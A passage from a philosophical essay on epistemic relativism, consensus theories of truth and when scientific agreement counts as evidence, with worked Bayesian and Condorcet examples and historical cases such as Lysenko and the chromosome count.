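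MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, finds this unconvincing. Basic rules conflict all the time. Induction leads us to expect that a stick is straight, and when it looks bent in water we trust induction over our eyes. Each rule supports a belief only provisionally, and a person has to weigh the rules against each other. Someone who counts scripture as one more source can weigh it in the same way without contradicting themselves.

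Kusch adds a contemporary example in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*. The American philosopher William Alston argued in 1991 that some people perceive God, and that such perception can justify beliefs much as eyesight does. Neither can be proved reliable without circular reasoning, but both are established social practices with ways of spotting errors. For instance, an apparent message from God that produces despair instead of peace may not be genuine. Trusting such perceptions does seem to be a basic rule that many people reject. A critic could reply that people who look at the same table largely agree about it, whereas people who report messages from God disagree much more. That is a reason to trust eyesight more, and Alston's followers can recognise it because they also care about contradictions.

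The historical record is awkward for both Rorty and Boghossian, because Galileo accepted the authority of scripture as well. Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, describes how the two men would have treated a claim about nature that conflicted with a literal reading of the Bible:

| The claim about nature | Galileo | Bellarmine |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has demonstrated it | Reinterpret the Bible | Reinterpret the Bible |
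| Nobody has demonstrated it yet, but somebody could | Suspend judgment | Keep the literal reading |
| Nobody could ever demonstrate it | Follow the Bible | Follow the Bible |

They differed over the middle row and over where the motion of the Earth belonged. Galileo put it in the middle row. Bellarmine probably put it in the last, and he had an astronomical argument for this. Tycho Brahe's model, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, predicted the phases of Venus just as well as Copernicus's did. Many astronomers of the time doubted that observation could ever decide between such models.

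Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that Galileo and Bellarmine shared their basic rules but disagreed about how to apply them to a situation no one had foreseen. Galileo extended the rules by treating steady progress in astronomy as a sign that proof would come. Bellarmine extended them by treating everything in the Bible as a matter of faith, since God was its author. Each could defend his extension only by assuming it. Vanrie and Van Dyck think both men were rational, and that nothing settled in advance which extension was correct.

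This argument is more careful than Rorty's, and I find it persuasive about 1615. Its relativism is mild, though. Vanrie and Van Dyck leave open whether there are absolute facts about which extensions are rational. Galileo and Bellarmine were also disagreeing about a single Earth, which either moves or doesn't. In the 1720s James Bradley discovered a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars, which the Earth's motion explains, and in 1835 the Church's index of forbidden books appeared without Copernicus. Vanrie and Van Dyck would say that such evidence counts only for people who have already adopted Galileo's approach. But Bellarmine had agreed that a real demonstration would require a new reading of the Bible, so his own side had a rule for changing its mind.

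### The same evidence and different starting points

MacFarlane describes the disagreement in terms of probability. According to Bayes's rule, a person who learns something new should multiply their earlier odds on a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. This ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. Suppose that each new discovery is 20 times as likely if the Earth moves as if it doesn't, and that the discoveries are independent. One person starts by thinking there is an even chance that the Earth moves. Another, who trusts a literal reading of the Bible, gives it one chance in a thousand.

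| Probability that the Earth moves | Open-minded observer | Believer in the literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 0.1% |
| After one discovery | 95% | 2% |
| After two | 99.8% | 29% |
| After three | 99.99% | 89% |

After the first discovery, one of them is nearly certain that the Earth moves and the other is nearly certain that it doesn't, and neither has broken the rule. MacFarlane takes this to support a version of the view that both are equally justified, given where they started. But they converge if the evidence keeps coming, unless one of them started with a probability of exactly zero. The calculation also shows what was right in Bellarmine's position. Copernicus's model and Brahe's both predicted the phases of Venus, so observing them multiplied the odds between the two models by 1, which left the odds unchanged.

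Boghossian has two objections to using this as a defence of relativism. Bayes's rule is itself an absolute standard, so anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that there are no absolute standards. And if every starting point is rational, then even the craziest beliefs are rational for someone whose starting point was crazy enough. He is more sympathetic to a modest view called permissiveness, on which the same evidence sometimes allows more than one reasonable response. A jury can split without any juror being unreasonable, because some people are more cautious than others. In the same way, WHO and the CDC could both have been reasonable in March 2020 if they had differed only over how much evidence of airborne transmission to require before acting, though that would not have made both right about the virus.

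### Living with two perspectives

Besides replying to objections, Kusch defends relativism in his 2016 paper by describing a relativist who moves between two perspectives. When she forms beliefs, she uses the standards she grew up with, because they seem right to her and others don't. When she reflects on those standards as an anthropologist would, she sees that other people's standards seem just as right to them, and that she has no neutral way to show that hers are better. The two perspectives can give different answers to the same question. Kusch thinks she can live with this by using judgment, and that requiring the two to be completely coherent with each other is too demanding.

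He also rejects some views that critics attribute to relativists, accepting that all cultures share a core of abilities and beliefs and that some epistemic systems may be faulty. He defends the claim that *some* systems are too different for either side to win the other over by rational argument, so that changing from one to the other would feel like a revolution in thought.

I think this answers the charge that relativism is absurd. It is less clear that it establishes relativism, since a change of mind can be traumatic just because the person had a lot invested in the old view. Accepting Kusch's view would also change little in practice. A fact-checker who followed him would still use her own standards at work and call a false post false. She would just be more willing to concede, on reflection, that she might have seen things differently if she had grown up elsewhere, which a fallibilist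 would concede too.

### Misinformation by system S

Suppose a parent posts that a vaccine caused their child's autism. A judge could reply "this is misinformation" or "this is misinformation by system S", where S is the set of standards that medical researchers use. The parent can accept the second reply even if they think those standards are worthless, because it only reports how the standards classify the post. Telling people that a belief is unjustified according to some system gives them no reason to drop the belief unless they already accept the system. Boghossian calls this the Normativity Problem.

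"This is misinformation" does contradict the parent, at least if the word implies falsity. A judge who says it has to provide evidence about vaccines, whereas a judge who makes the relative statement needs only evidence about S. The relative statement can also be correct when the post is true. For example, it would have been correct about a 1920 article calling Piltdown Man a forgery.

To get from the relative statement to the plain one, the judge also needs the premise that S is a good guide to the truth on this kind of question. The judge can often argue for this premise using rules the parent shares. The parent used observation and induction when they noticed a change in the child after the injection and inferred a cause. Researchers use the same methods on many more children, and compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones.

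The damage epistemic relativism would do depends on how misinformation is defined. If misinformation is false information, relativism about justification affects only whether the judge has good grounds for the verdict, not whether the post is false. If misinformation is whatever goes against the weight of the evidence, as in the National Academies' definition, the threat is more direct, because relativists think evidence has weight only relative to an epistemic system.

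The relative statement is still useful to a researcher who has checked posts only against official recommendations. The researcher can make it without being a relativist, just as a lawyer can say what is illegal in France without thinking French law is as good as any other.

People sometimes favour relativism because they don't want the powerful to impose their standards on everybody else. Boghossian replies that if the powerful can only criticise the oppressed by their own standards, the oppressed can only criticise the powerful by theirs. A whistleblower such as Brook Jackson needs to be able to say that a clinical trial was badly run, not just that it was badly run by the standards of people who think as she does.

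### Factual relativism in politics

Political scientists use a similar term, "factual relativism", for something quite different. In *The Implications of Epistemic Polarization and Factual Relativism for Misinformation Research*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2025) use it for the growing tendency to treat facts as subjective and partisan, and to dismiss unwelcome ones as opinions. They connect this tendency with epistemic polarization, in which opposed political camps come to hold conflicting sets of factual beliefs.

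An epistemic relativist's theory applies to their own standards as much as to anyone else's, whereas the political habit of dismissing inconvenient facts as opinion is selective. A politician who calls the unemployment rate a matter of opinion when it rises, but quotes it when it falls, isn't applying any theory of justification. Accusing journalists of spreading "fake news" is not relativist either, since the accusation makes sense only if there is real news. Kusch (2020), in *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, likewise separates defensible forms of relativism from post-truth thinking. Refuting relativism would therefore probably do little to stop the political habit, which is also no evidence that relativism is true.

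Hameleers and van der Meer illustrate the trend with Donald Trump's attacks on scientists and judges, Elon Musk's use of his platform X, and Meta's retreat from fact-checking in early 2025. These examples make the trend plausible but don't measure it. As reasons for hope, they point to studies finding that people come across sources from outside their own camp, and that those who distrust journalists don't systematically reject the aims of journalism. These findings suggest that many people on both sides still share rules of evidence and mainly disagree about whom to trust.

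They recommend that journalists and fact-checkers put more effort into helping people find reliable information, and less into warning them about deception. They also recommend that fact-checkers and journalists explain how they reach their verdicts and declare possible biases. Readers who doubt a verdict can then check the reasoning and object to a particular step. A politician who dismisses the verdict because it is inconvenient will probably not read the explanation, but some of that politician's supporters might.

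## Consensus as a definition of truth

Fact-checkers hope that readers who follow their reasoning will agree with their verdicts. Some philosophers have gone further and held that truth consists in this kind of agreement. If they are right, people can judge information by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's personal outlook, without having to compare claims with bare facts. Sharevski and colleagues assumed something similar when they wrote that establishing a universal truth depends on collective consensus, and Southwell and colleagues credited the idea to Jürgen Habermas. How good the standard is depends on who has to agree and under what conditions.

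### Four kinds of agreement

The simplest version defines truth as current agreement. *A Framework for Validating IS Research* (Mingers and Standing, 2017) summarises the consensus theory as the view that truth is whatever a relevant community of enquirers agrees on. Richard Rorty came close to this in 1979, when he described truth as whatever the people around us will normally "let us get away with saying". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he later admitted that the phrase was provocative and said that nobody can define truth.

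Charles Sanders Peirce, an American scientist and logician, defined truth in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". By "fated" he meant only that the outcome is sure to come about. One of his examples was the speed of light, which some investigators work out from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, others from the apparent shift of the stars, and others from experiments on the ground. Their first results may differ, but they converge as the methods improve. In 1901 he described truth in terms of an "ideal limit" that endless investigation would approach, so his account doesn't require inquiry to finish.

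Hilary Putnam tied truth to justification under ideal conditions rather than to agreement in the distant future. In 1981 he argued that a claim can be true even if nobody can justify it here and now, but not if nobody could justify it under any conditions. He later explained that the ideal conditions for judging whether there is a chair in his study are roughly being in the study with good light and good eyesight.

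In a 1973 essay, the German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas made the truth of a statement depend on "the potential agreement of everyone else". Lafont (1995) translates part of the essay and criticises it in *Truth, Knowledge and Reality*. For Habermas, this agreement has to come from a discussion in which only the better argument counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the conditions he considers most important: the discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, everyone has an equal voice, nobody deceives others or themselves, and nobody coerces anyone.

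### Three hard cases

Three cases test these definitions, two real and one invented. Biologists agreed for more than thirty years that human cells have 48 chromosomes. In 1948 the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences endorsed Trofim Lysenko's doctrine that plants and animals inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life, and many geneticists who disagreed then lost their posts. In the invented case, a Roman baker sneezed three times while alone in his shop one morning, and the sneezes left no trace.

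| Truth is agreement | 48 chromosomes | Lysenko's doctrine | The baker's sneezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Makes the error true | Makes the error true | Makes no number true |
| At the end of inquiry | Right verdict | Right verdict | Doubtful |
| Under ideal conditions | Right verdict | Right verdict | Right verdict |
| In an unforced discussion | Depends on the evidence available | Right verdict | Makes no number true |

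Defining truth as present agreement fails in every case. A defender of the definition could point out that geneticists abroad never accepted Lysenko's doctrine, so the relevant community had not agreed. But then someone has to decide which community is relevant, and Lysenko's supporters could have decided that foreign geneticists did not belong to it.

Peirce granted that human perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts. He thought the claim still wouldn't be true, because another species that took up the investigation would eventually reach a different opinion. He also rejected agreement imposed by authority, complaining that when the Church settled opinion, "truth" meant little more than the Catholic faith.

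Peirce raised the problem of lost events himself, mentioning forgotten facts of history and the lost books of the ancients. He answered that nobody can say of any clear question that enough investigation would never solve it. A few years earlier, he pointed out, nobody would have expected us to learn what the stars are made of. But astronomers still had starlight to analyse, whereas nothing remains of the baker's morning. Peirce's hope is a sensible policy for researchers, who can't tell in advance which questions are hopeless, but it doesn't follow that somebody will eventually answer every question.

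The baker's sneezes are less of a problem for Putnam. Having ideal conditions for counting them means being in the shop that morning, and anyone there would have counted three.

Habermas's conditions rule out Lysenko's consensus, which was reached by excluding people. But applying them requires judging who is capable of contributing, and groups that expel dissenters usually call them incompetent. The chromosome count is harder for Habermas to handle. The discussion was not entirely open, since Russian researchers were using the salt treatment long before their Western colleagues heard of it. But in the 1920s nobody had a good way to spread the chromosomes apart, so even a perfectly free discussion would probably have settled on 48. Habermas could add that the agreement must also survive all later evidence. His definition would then be very close to Peirce's, and would depend less on the fairness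 of the discussion than on the quality of evidence such as microscope slides.

### What explains the agreement

People usually agree on a claim because it seems true to them. Biologists accepted after 1956 that humans have 46 chromosomes because they could see 46 on the slides, and they could see 46 because human cells have that many. Saying that the agreement makes the number 46 reverses this explanation. Peirce's example of investigators measuring the speed of light has the same difficulty. He wrote that they are carried to one conclusion "by a force outside of themselves", and the obvious explanation for their converging on one speed is that light has that speed.

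Agreement does make some claims true. A banknote is worth ten pounds because people accept it as worth ten pounds, and Pluto is officially not a planet because of the astronomers' vote in 2006. Agreement can settle these claims because people created money and the official definition of a planet. People did not create chromosomes, so agreement cannot make a claim about them true.

Peirce replied that reality is independent of what any finite number of people think, though not necessarily of thought in general. But this doesn't explain why investigation leads to one opinion rather than another. Cheryl Misak, a philosopher who defends a descendant of his view, drops the claim that it defines truth. She thinks Peirce's idea helps spell out what we commit ourselves to when we call a belief true, which is that it would stand up to further inquiry. The objection doesn't apply to her claim, which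 isn't about what makes the belief true.

Lafont finds a related fault in Habermas's version, in which a statement is true when the claim a speaker makes in asserting it is justified. If "justified" means that the assertion amounts to knowledge, the definition is empty, because knowledge already requires truth. If it means only that good reasons support the assertion, the definition is wrong, since museum visitors in 1920 had good reasons to believe in Piltdown Man. Lafont adds, following Putnam, that justification comes in degrees and people can lose it, but a statement is either true or false, and a true one does not stop being true when new evidence turns up.

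### An agreement nobody can consult

A fact-checker who wants to know whether a post is true today can't ask what inquirers will think after endless investigation. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, turned this problem into a dilemma for anyone who appeals to ideal conditions. Once spelled out, the conditions either still allow mistakes or are so ideal that they have nothing to do with human abilities. Good light and good eyesight, for example, don't protect Putnam from a convincing hologram of a chair. He could add the condition that nothing in the room is misleading. But then the conditions guarantee a true belief only because they rule out every source of error, and to check that they hold, he would already have to know whether there was a chair.

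Defenders can answer that a definition doesn't have to provide a test. Physicists explain temperature by the motion of molecules, but people measure it with thermometers. The correspondence theory doesn't provide a test either, since people can learn the facts only by investigating. The reply is fair, but it gives up much of what made consensus attractive as a reference point, because an ideal agreement is no easier to reach than the facts it was supposed to replace.

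### Agreeing that we agree

Whether a consensus exists is itself a factual question, which is a problem for the idea that truth is present agreement. For example, everyone in a village might privately believe that the well is polluted while thinking that the others disagree.

1. Suppose that a claim is true if and only if the villagers all believe it.
2. They all believe that the well is polluted, so it is true that the well is polluted.
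3. They don't believe that they all believe this. So it is not true that they all believe it.
4. But they do all believe it, as step 2 says.

The definition leads to a contradiction if the community is ever mistaken about its own opinions. A defender might say that a real consensus has to be public, not just a shared private belief. The villagers would then have to agree about the well, agree that they agree, agree about that, and so on without end.

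An endless series isn't always a problem. If snow is white, then it is true that snow is white, and it is true that this is true, and so on, but every step depends on the colour of snow. In the series of agreements, each agreement exists only because of a further one, so the series never reaches a fact that could support the rest. The natural way to stop it is to allow that facts about what people believe don't depend on agreement. But then some truths don't consist in agreement, and it is hard to see why facts about beliefs should be independent of it when facts about wells are not.

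The ideal versions avoid the contradiction, because ideal inquirers presumably know what they themselves believe. But these versions still depend on a fact about what such inquirers would conclude. Peirce said that reality depends on "the real fact that investigation is destined to lead" to a belief in it. If that fact also consists in a destined agreement, it depends on a further fact of the same kind, and so on. If it doesn't, Peirce's definition leaves at least one fact unexplained.

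### If every truth could be known

The ideal definitions face a further objection from logic. If truth is what people would accept after enough inquiry or under good enough conditions, then it seems that someone could come to know any truth. Frederic Fitch published an argument in 1963 that this leads to an absurd conclusion. He had received it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom researchers identified in 2005 as the logician Alonzo Church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets out the proof, which runs as follows when applied to the baker:

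1. Suppose that every truth could be known by someone at some time.
2. Suppose also that some truth is never known by anyone. Let it be that the baker sneezed three times.
3. Then this longer claim is true as well: "The baker sneezed three times, and nobody ever knows it."
4. By step 1, someone could know the longer claim.
5. Anyone who knew it would know both parts. They would know that the baker sneezed three times, and they would know that nobody ever knows this.
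6. People can know only what is true. So nobody would ever know that the baker sneezed three times.
7. But the person in step 5 would know it. This is a contradiction, so nobody could know the longer claim.
8. Step 7 contradicts step 4, so the suppositions in steps 1 and 2 can't both be right.
9. So if every truth could be known, there is no truth that nobody ever knows. Every truth is known by someone at some time.

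Let *Kp* mean that someone at some time knows that *p*, and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". Fitch's argument shows that if *p* → ◇*Kp* holds for every claim *p*, then *p* → *Kp* also holds for every claim.

The argument applies to Peirce's and Putnam's definitions, and to Habermas's early one if everyone's potential agreement would amount to knowledge. Replacing "knows" with "rationally believes" does not help, because similar arguments work for rational belief. Definitions based on present agreement escape the argument, but only because their defenders already accept something like its absurd conclusion, that there are no truths beyond those a community has reached. The ideal versions were meant to avoid that conclusion.

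Some of their defenders adopt intuitionistic logic, in which showing that a claim can't be false is not enough to show that it is true. Step 9 then yields only that no truth is unknown, not that every truth is known. Timothy Williamson showed that this position is consistent. But it still implies that if nobody ever knows a claim, the claim is false. So if nobody ever knows how many times the baker sneezed, he did not sneeze three times, and by the same reasoning he did not sneeze twice, once or not at all. An intuitionist has to avoid this by refusing to say that the number will never be known, which is odd, because the example was chosen so that nothing could reveal it.

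Dorothy Edgington proposed in 1985 that the person who knows might belong to a situation that never occurred. In that situation, someone in the shop could know that in *our* history the baker sneezed three times unobserved, without contradiction, because they would not be an observer in our history. Williamson objected that it is hard to see how a person in an imaginary situation could think about our history in particular, since nothing connects the two.

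Neil Tennant limits the principle to truths that people could know without contradiction, which excludes the claim in step 3. Critics object that his only reason for the limit is to avoid Fitch's argument. He replies that the interesting question was always whether some truths are unknowable for reasons other than logic. That is a good reply about knowledge, but a principle that leaves out some truths can't define truth. Michael Dummett's version does better here because it applies the principle only to basic statements and builds up the truth of complex ones from their parts, so the claim in step 3 is true if both of its halves are. But it still requires that someone could know how often the baker sneezed. Ordinary lost facts like this may therefore be a bigger problem for these definitions than Fitch's argument is.

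### Why Putnam and Habermas changed their minds

Putnam abandoned his definition in the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reason was that he could not explain how anyone would establish what the ideal conditions are, or whether they hold. Doing so from outside every theory would require the God's-eye view he had rejected, and doing so from within one's current theory would be circular. *Truth and Reality*, which compares his development with Peirce's, describes how Putnam also came to think the dispute about realism belonged to the philosophy of perception. If people directly perceive things outside themselves, those things can make their beliefs true or false without an ideal audience. He came to accept that true empirical statements correspond to actual states of affairs, though he doubted that all truths do so in the same way.

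Habermas soon saw problems in his 1973 essay, and he never allowed it to appear in English. In an essay of 1996, included in Habermas (1998), *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, he grouped his old definition with Putnam's and accepted Davidson's dilemma as an objection to both. He also found the idea of a final consensus paradoxical, because people who had reached it would have nothing left to discuss. A discussion can come close to including everyone alive and treating them equally, but it cannot include evidence that nobody has found yet. So even a claim that withstood every attempt to refute it would not be true for that reason. (When Southwell and colleagues summarised his consensus view in 2017, he had therefore given it up about twenty years earlier.)

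Habermas still had to explain why a good argument entitles us to treat its conclusion as true. His answer starts from everyday life, where people can't treat everything as a hypothesis. We step onto a bridge because we take it to be safe. If it starts to sway, we ask questions, and once we have answered every objection we can think of, we have no reason to keep doubting and we use the bridge again. This assumes a single world that is the same for everyone, which is why even our best argument can be wrong. Lafont had recommended in 1995 that he connect truth with this assumption, which was already part of his theory of communication.

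Habermas kept ideal agreement as the definition of moral rightness. In his view, a moral rule is valid if everyone it affects could freely accept its consequences. Defining rightness by agreement is more plausible than defining truths about chromosomes that way, because a rule for living together has to be acceptable to the people who live by it. The definition is still open to the objection about explanation, since people may accept a rule because they already see that it is fair.

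### Agreement as a goal

Rorty thought philosophers could drop truth and instead seek unforced agreement among larger and more varied groups. Habermas replied that someone who thinks truth is whatever their own group accepts has no reason to care whether strangers agree. People who believe there is a fact to get right do have a reason, because strangers may have noticed something they missed. Huw Price, a pragmatist like Misak, similarly argues that without truth as a standard, nobody would feel that a disagreement needed settling.

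Consensus makes sense as a goal of inquiry, as long as the inquirers want to agree on what is true. It can also be a sign of truth, and Habermas's conditions help in judging how good a sign it is, even though nobody can certify that a discussion meets them. A judge can look for excluded critics, suppressed arguments and threats, and trust the agreement less if they find any. The agreement of Soviet biologists in 1949 was poor evidence about heredity, because many who would have objected had lost their jobs.

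## Consensus as evidence of truth

People's agreement can be strong evidence when they are free to reach their own conclusions, which Soviet biologists under Lysenko were not. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet calculated how strong that evidence is in the simplest case.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem is about an odd number of judges voting on a question with two possible answers. Each judge has the same probability *p* of being right, regardless of whether the others are right. If *p* is above 50%, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. If *p* is below 50%, a majority is less likely to be right than a single judge, and adding judges lowers its chance further.

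Suppose each of three judges is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Similar sums give these figures for larger groups:

| Number of judges | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
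| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The majority's 98% chance of being right depends heavily on the judges' independence. If the 101 judges are equally likely to think for themselves or to all copy one judge, the majority is right with probability 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 79%.

A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence of truth than a split one. If 101 judges, each right 60% of the time, either vote independently or all copy one judge, then a unanimous vote was almost certainly copied, because independent judges would all agree less than once in a billion billion votes. The verdict therefore has only one judge's 60% chance of being right. A vote of 61 to 40 can only come from independent judges, and it is about 5,000 times as likely if the majority is right as if it is wrong.

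Nobody knows the accuracy of real experts so exactly. Miller notes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, a survey of the philosophical debate, that it is unclear in which real cases the theorem's conditions hold, or how anyone could tell. Both conditions probably failed for the chromosome count. The researchers who arrived at 48 knew what others had found, so they weren't independent. The crowded chromosomes also misled them in the same direction, so examining more cells the same way would have made the wrong answer seem more secure.

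### Would they have agreed anyway?

Experts' agreement can be evidence for a claim even if they are not completely independent of one another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that a second expert's agreement adds support only so far as that expert is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Followers who repeat whatever their guru says therefore add no support, while a scientist who critically checks a colleague's argument adds some, even if the colleague influenced them.

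The same test works for a whole group. By Bayes's rule, learning that a group agrees on a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by

probability that they would agree if it were true / probability that they would agree if it were false.

A group's agreement on a claim multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a ratio: the probability that the group would agree if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would agree if the claim were false. The first probability can't exceed 1. So if there is one chance in ten that the group would have agreed even if the claim were false, its agreement multiplies the odds by at most ten, however many members it has. Someone who started at 50% should end up no higher than about 91%. Lysenko's supporters would have agreed with him whether or not he was right, so the ratio was close to 1 and their agreement was almost no evidence for his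 claims.

The bottom number is hard to estimate. Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, suggests we can presume that a consensus reflects knowledge if shared knowledge explains it better than any rival explanation does. In Tucker's view, this is so when the group is large, nobody forced its members to agree, and they share no interest, ideology or bias that could explain their agreement.

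Boaz Miller replies that several unrelated biases can push people to the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, though they had no single bias in common. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory, that bacteria caused ulcers, in 1954. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies had little reason to support the bacterial theory, because it implied that one course of antibiotics could replace years of antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria to show that they made him ill, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize.

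### Miller's three conditions

*When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller, 2013) keeps Tucker's idea of looking for the best explanation of a consensus but changes the conditions, to rule out three reasons other than shared knowledge why a group might agree. The members might be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Misleading evidence or a shared prejudice might repeatedly lead them to the wrong conclusion. Or they might agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on the dangers of radiation that hid major disagreements among them. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

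Miller thinks a consensus probably reflects knowledge to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- **Shared standards.** The members mean the same thing by their words and accept the same kinds of evidence. A United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994 reached agreement partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so there was little for the delegates to know together.
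- **Varied evidence.** Different methods, with different weaknesses, all seem to support the claim, and nobody is suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity.** The members differ in background, employer and interests.

The last condition is controversial, because varied evidence might seem to be enough. Miller answers with an invented case in which chemists and epidemiologists all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Their studies have no obvious flaw in common, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of them. The evidence is still varied, but the companies' influence explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, thinks stricter methods of assessing evidence could solve this problem without requiring diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder to reach a firm assessment.

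Stegenga may be right in principle, but outsiders can rarely judge a study's methods, whereas they can often find out who paid for it. Diversity also matters for reasons other than money. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor gives examples in the Nautilus interview *Why Misinformation Is About Who You Trust, Not What You Think*. In the 1970s, researchers left women with jobs out of studies of menopausal hormones because they assumed these women's hormones were abnormal. Research on primate social behaviour concentrated on males until more women joined the field and studied the females.

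It is hard to say how much diversity is enough. Nineteenth-century chemists got a good deal right before most universities admitted women, so a consensus can be reliable without including them. Which differences matter must depend on the claim. For claims about passive smoking, for example, it matters whether the researchers took tobacco money.

The condition that a consensus rest on varied evidence would have given biologists in 1950 a reason to doubt that humans have 48 chromosomes, because the studies supporting that figure all relied on the same kind of counting.

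### Solomon and Oreskes

The philosopher Miriam Solomon is much more suspicious of consensus. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she calls anything that influences a scientist's choice of theory a "decision vector". These influences can be empirical, such as a theory's successful predictions, or non-empirical, such as pride, ideology or a taste for simplicity. She argues that scientists should divide themselves among rival theories in proportion to the theories' empirical successes, so a community should agree only if one theory has all the successes. This is rare, and she finds that historical consensuses often formed because non-empirical influences happened to favor the same theory.

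Solomon extended this criticism in 2015 to the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, where panels wrote joint statements on medical questions. She argued that a statement was premature if the evidence was insufficient and redundant if the evidence was already clear, and that the panels usually missed the short period in between when they might have helped. Defenders answer that doctors and officials have practical questions that researchers' papers don't directly address.

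Solomon's rule suits people deciding how to distribute research money. It is less useful to a patient, who would have to know each theory's successes to apply it. Doctors can also agree on a treatment while some of them keep testing alternatives.

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, gives consensus a larger role. In a 2019 Undark interview, *Why Trust in Science Is Critical*, she describes scientific knowledge as "fundamentally consensual", meaning that it consists of claims that have survived the community's scrutiny. According to The Conversation's *Why should we trust science?*, she thinks we have reason to trust science to the extent that the relevant scientists agree. She does not recommend blind trust, and warns that experts have often been wrong. She had earlier searched a database for research papers on "global climate change" and found that none of the abstracts rejected human-caused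 warming. She considered this agreement credible for reasons such as the theory's successful predictions and the different kinds of evidence for it.

Miller objects that, in this explanation, the agreement itself doesn't make a theory more credible. If only a minority of scientists accepted a theory with all those features, it would still be the more credible one. That is true for someone who can check the features, but most people can't, and for them the agreement of those who did check is evidence that the theory has them. Oreskes's emphasis on scrutiny explains why it matters that the scientists looked for mistakes.

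Outsiders can also easily misjudge how well a community scrutinizes its claims. Helen Longino proposed that a community's agreement counts as knowledge if the community has public venues for criticism, responds to criticism, has public standards, and gives people authority only for their ability and expertise. Goldman objected that creationists with their own peer-reviewed journal might seem to meet these conditions.

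### How networks settle on a false belief

Even perfectly honest and rational scientists can end up agreeing on something false. Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall show this with computer simulations in their book *The Misinformation Age* (2019). Each simulated scientist tries whichever of two actions, such as two treatments, they currently think is better, shares the results with linked colleagues, and updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

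A small example shows what can go wrong. An old treatment works half the time, and a new one works 60% of the time. Two researchers know only that the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and they lean very slightly towards 60%. Each tries it on ten patients. A researcher who then thinks the new treatment is worse goes back to the old one and learns nothing more about the new one.

| | Researchers work separately | Researchers pool their results |
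|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given researcher gives up the better treatment | 17% | 13% |
| Chance that both give it up | 3% | 13% |

When researchers pool their results, each is less likely to be misled, but the chance that nobody continues testing the better treatment more than quadruples. In larger simulated communities, Kevin Zollman found a similar trade-off between how fast scientists communicate and how reliably they find the truth.

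In a review of O'Connor and Weatherall's *The Misinformation Age* that shares the book's title, Nash explains that the simulated scientists usually come to agree on the truth in the basic version, where they respond only to evidence and trust everyone's results equally. O'Connor and Weatherall then change these assumptions. If the scientists doubt the results of colleagues who disagree with them, the community can split permanently into two camps. If they want to conform, they hold false beliefs more often.

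Adding a propagandist has the largest effect. In the example above, if 100 honest teams each tried the new treatment on ten patients, about 17 of them would see it do worse than the old one. A company that sells the old treatment could send a health minister only those 17 reports. In the simulations, this kind of selective reporting can lead policymakers to agree on the false belief while the scientists agree on the true one. According to O'Connor, the tobacco industry did something similar when it publicised genuine studies in which mice painted with tobacco tar did not get cancer.

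The simulations don't show how often any of this happens. The scientists in them always have two options, one of which is better, and their results favour the better one on average. Nash points out that some real disagreements don't fit this description. For example, geologists who disagree about the start of the Anthropocene, the proposed age of human influence, may be using different definitions rather than making mistakes. She adds that O'Connor and Weatherall move too quickly from simple models to recommendations, such as legal restrictions on scientific misinformation. The models do support the point that, in judging a consensus, it matters whether anyone is still testing the alternative.

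### Discarded theories

History provides a more general reason to distrust scientific agreement. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that were successful in their day and that scientists later rejected. The list includes phlogiston, caloric (a fluid that supposedly made things hot), and the ether through which light waves were thought to travel. People often put the argument he inspired like this:

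1. Many past theories explained and predicted a great deal.
2. We now think that most of them were false and that some of the things they described don't exist.
3. So success is a poor sign that a theory is true.
4. We believe today's theories because they are successful. So we have no good reason to think they are true.

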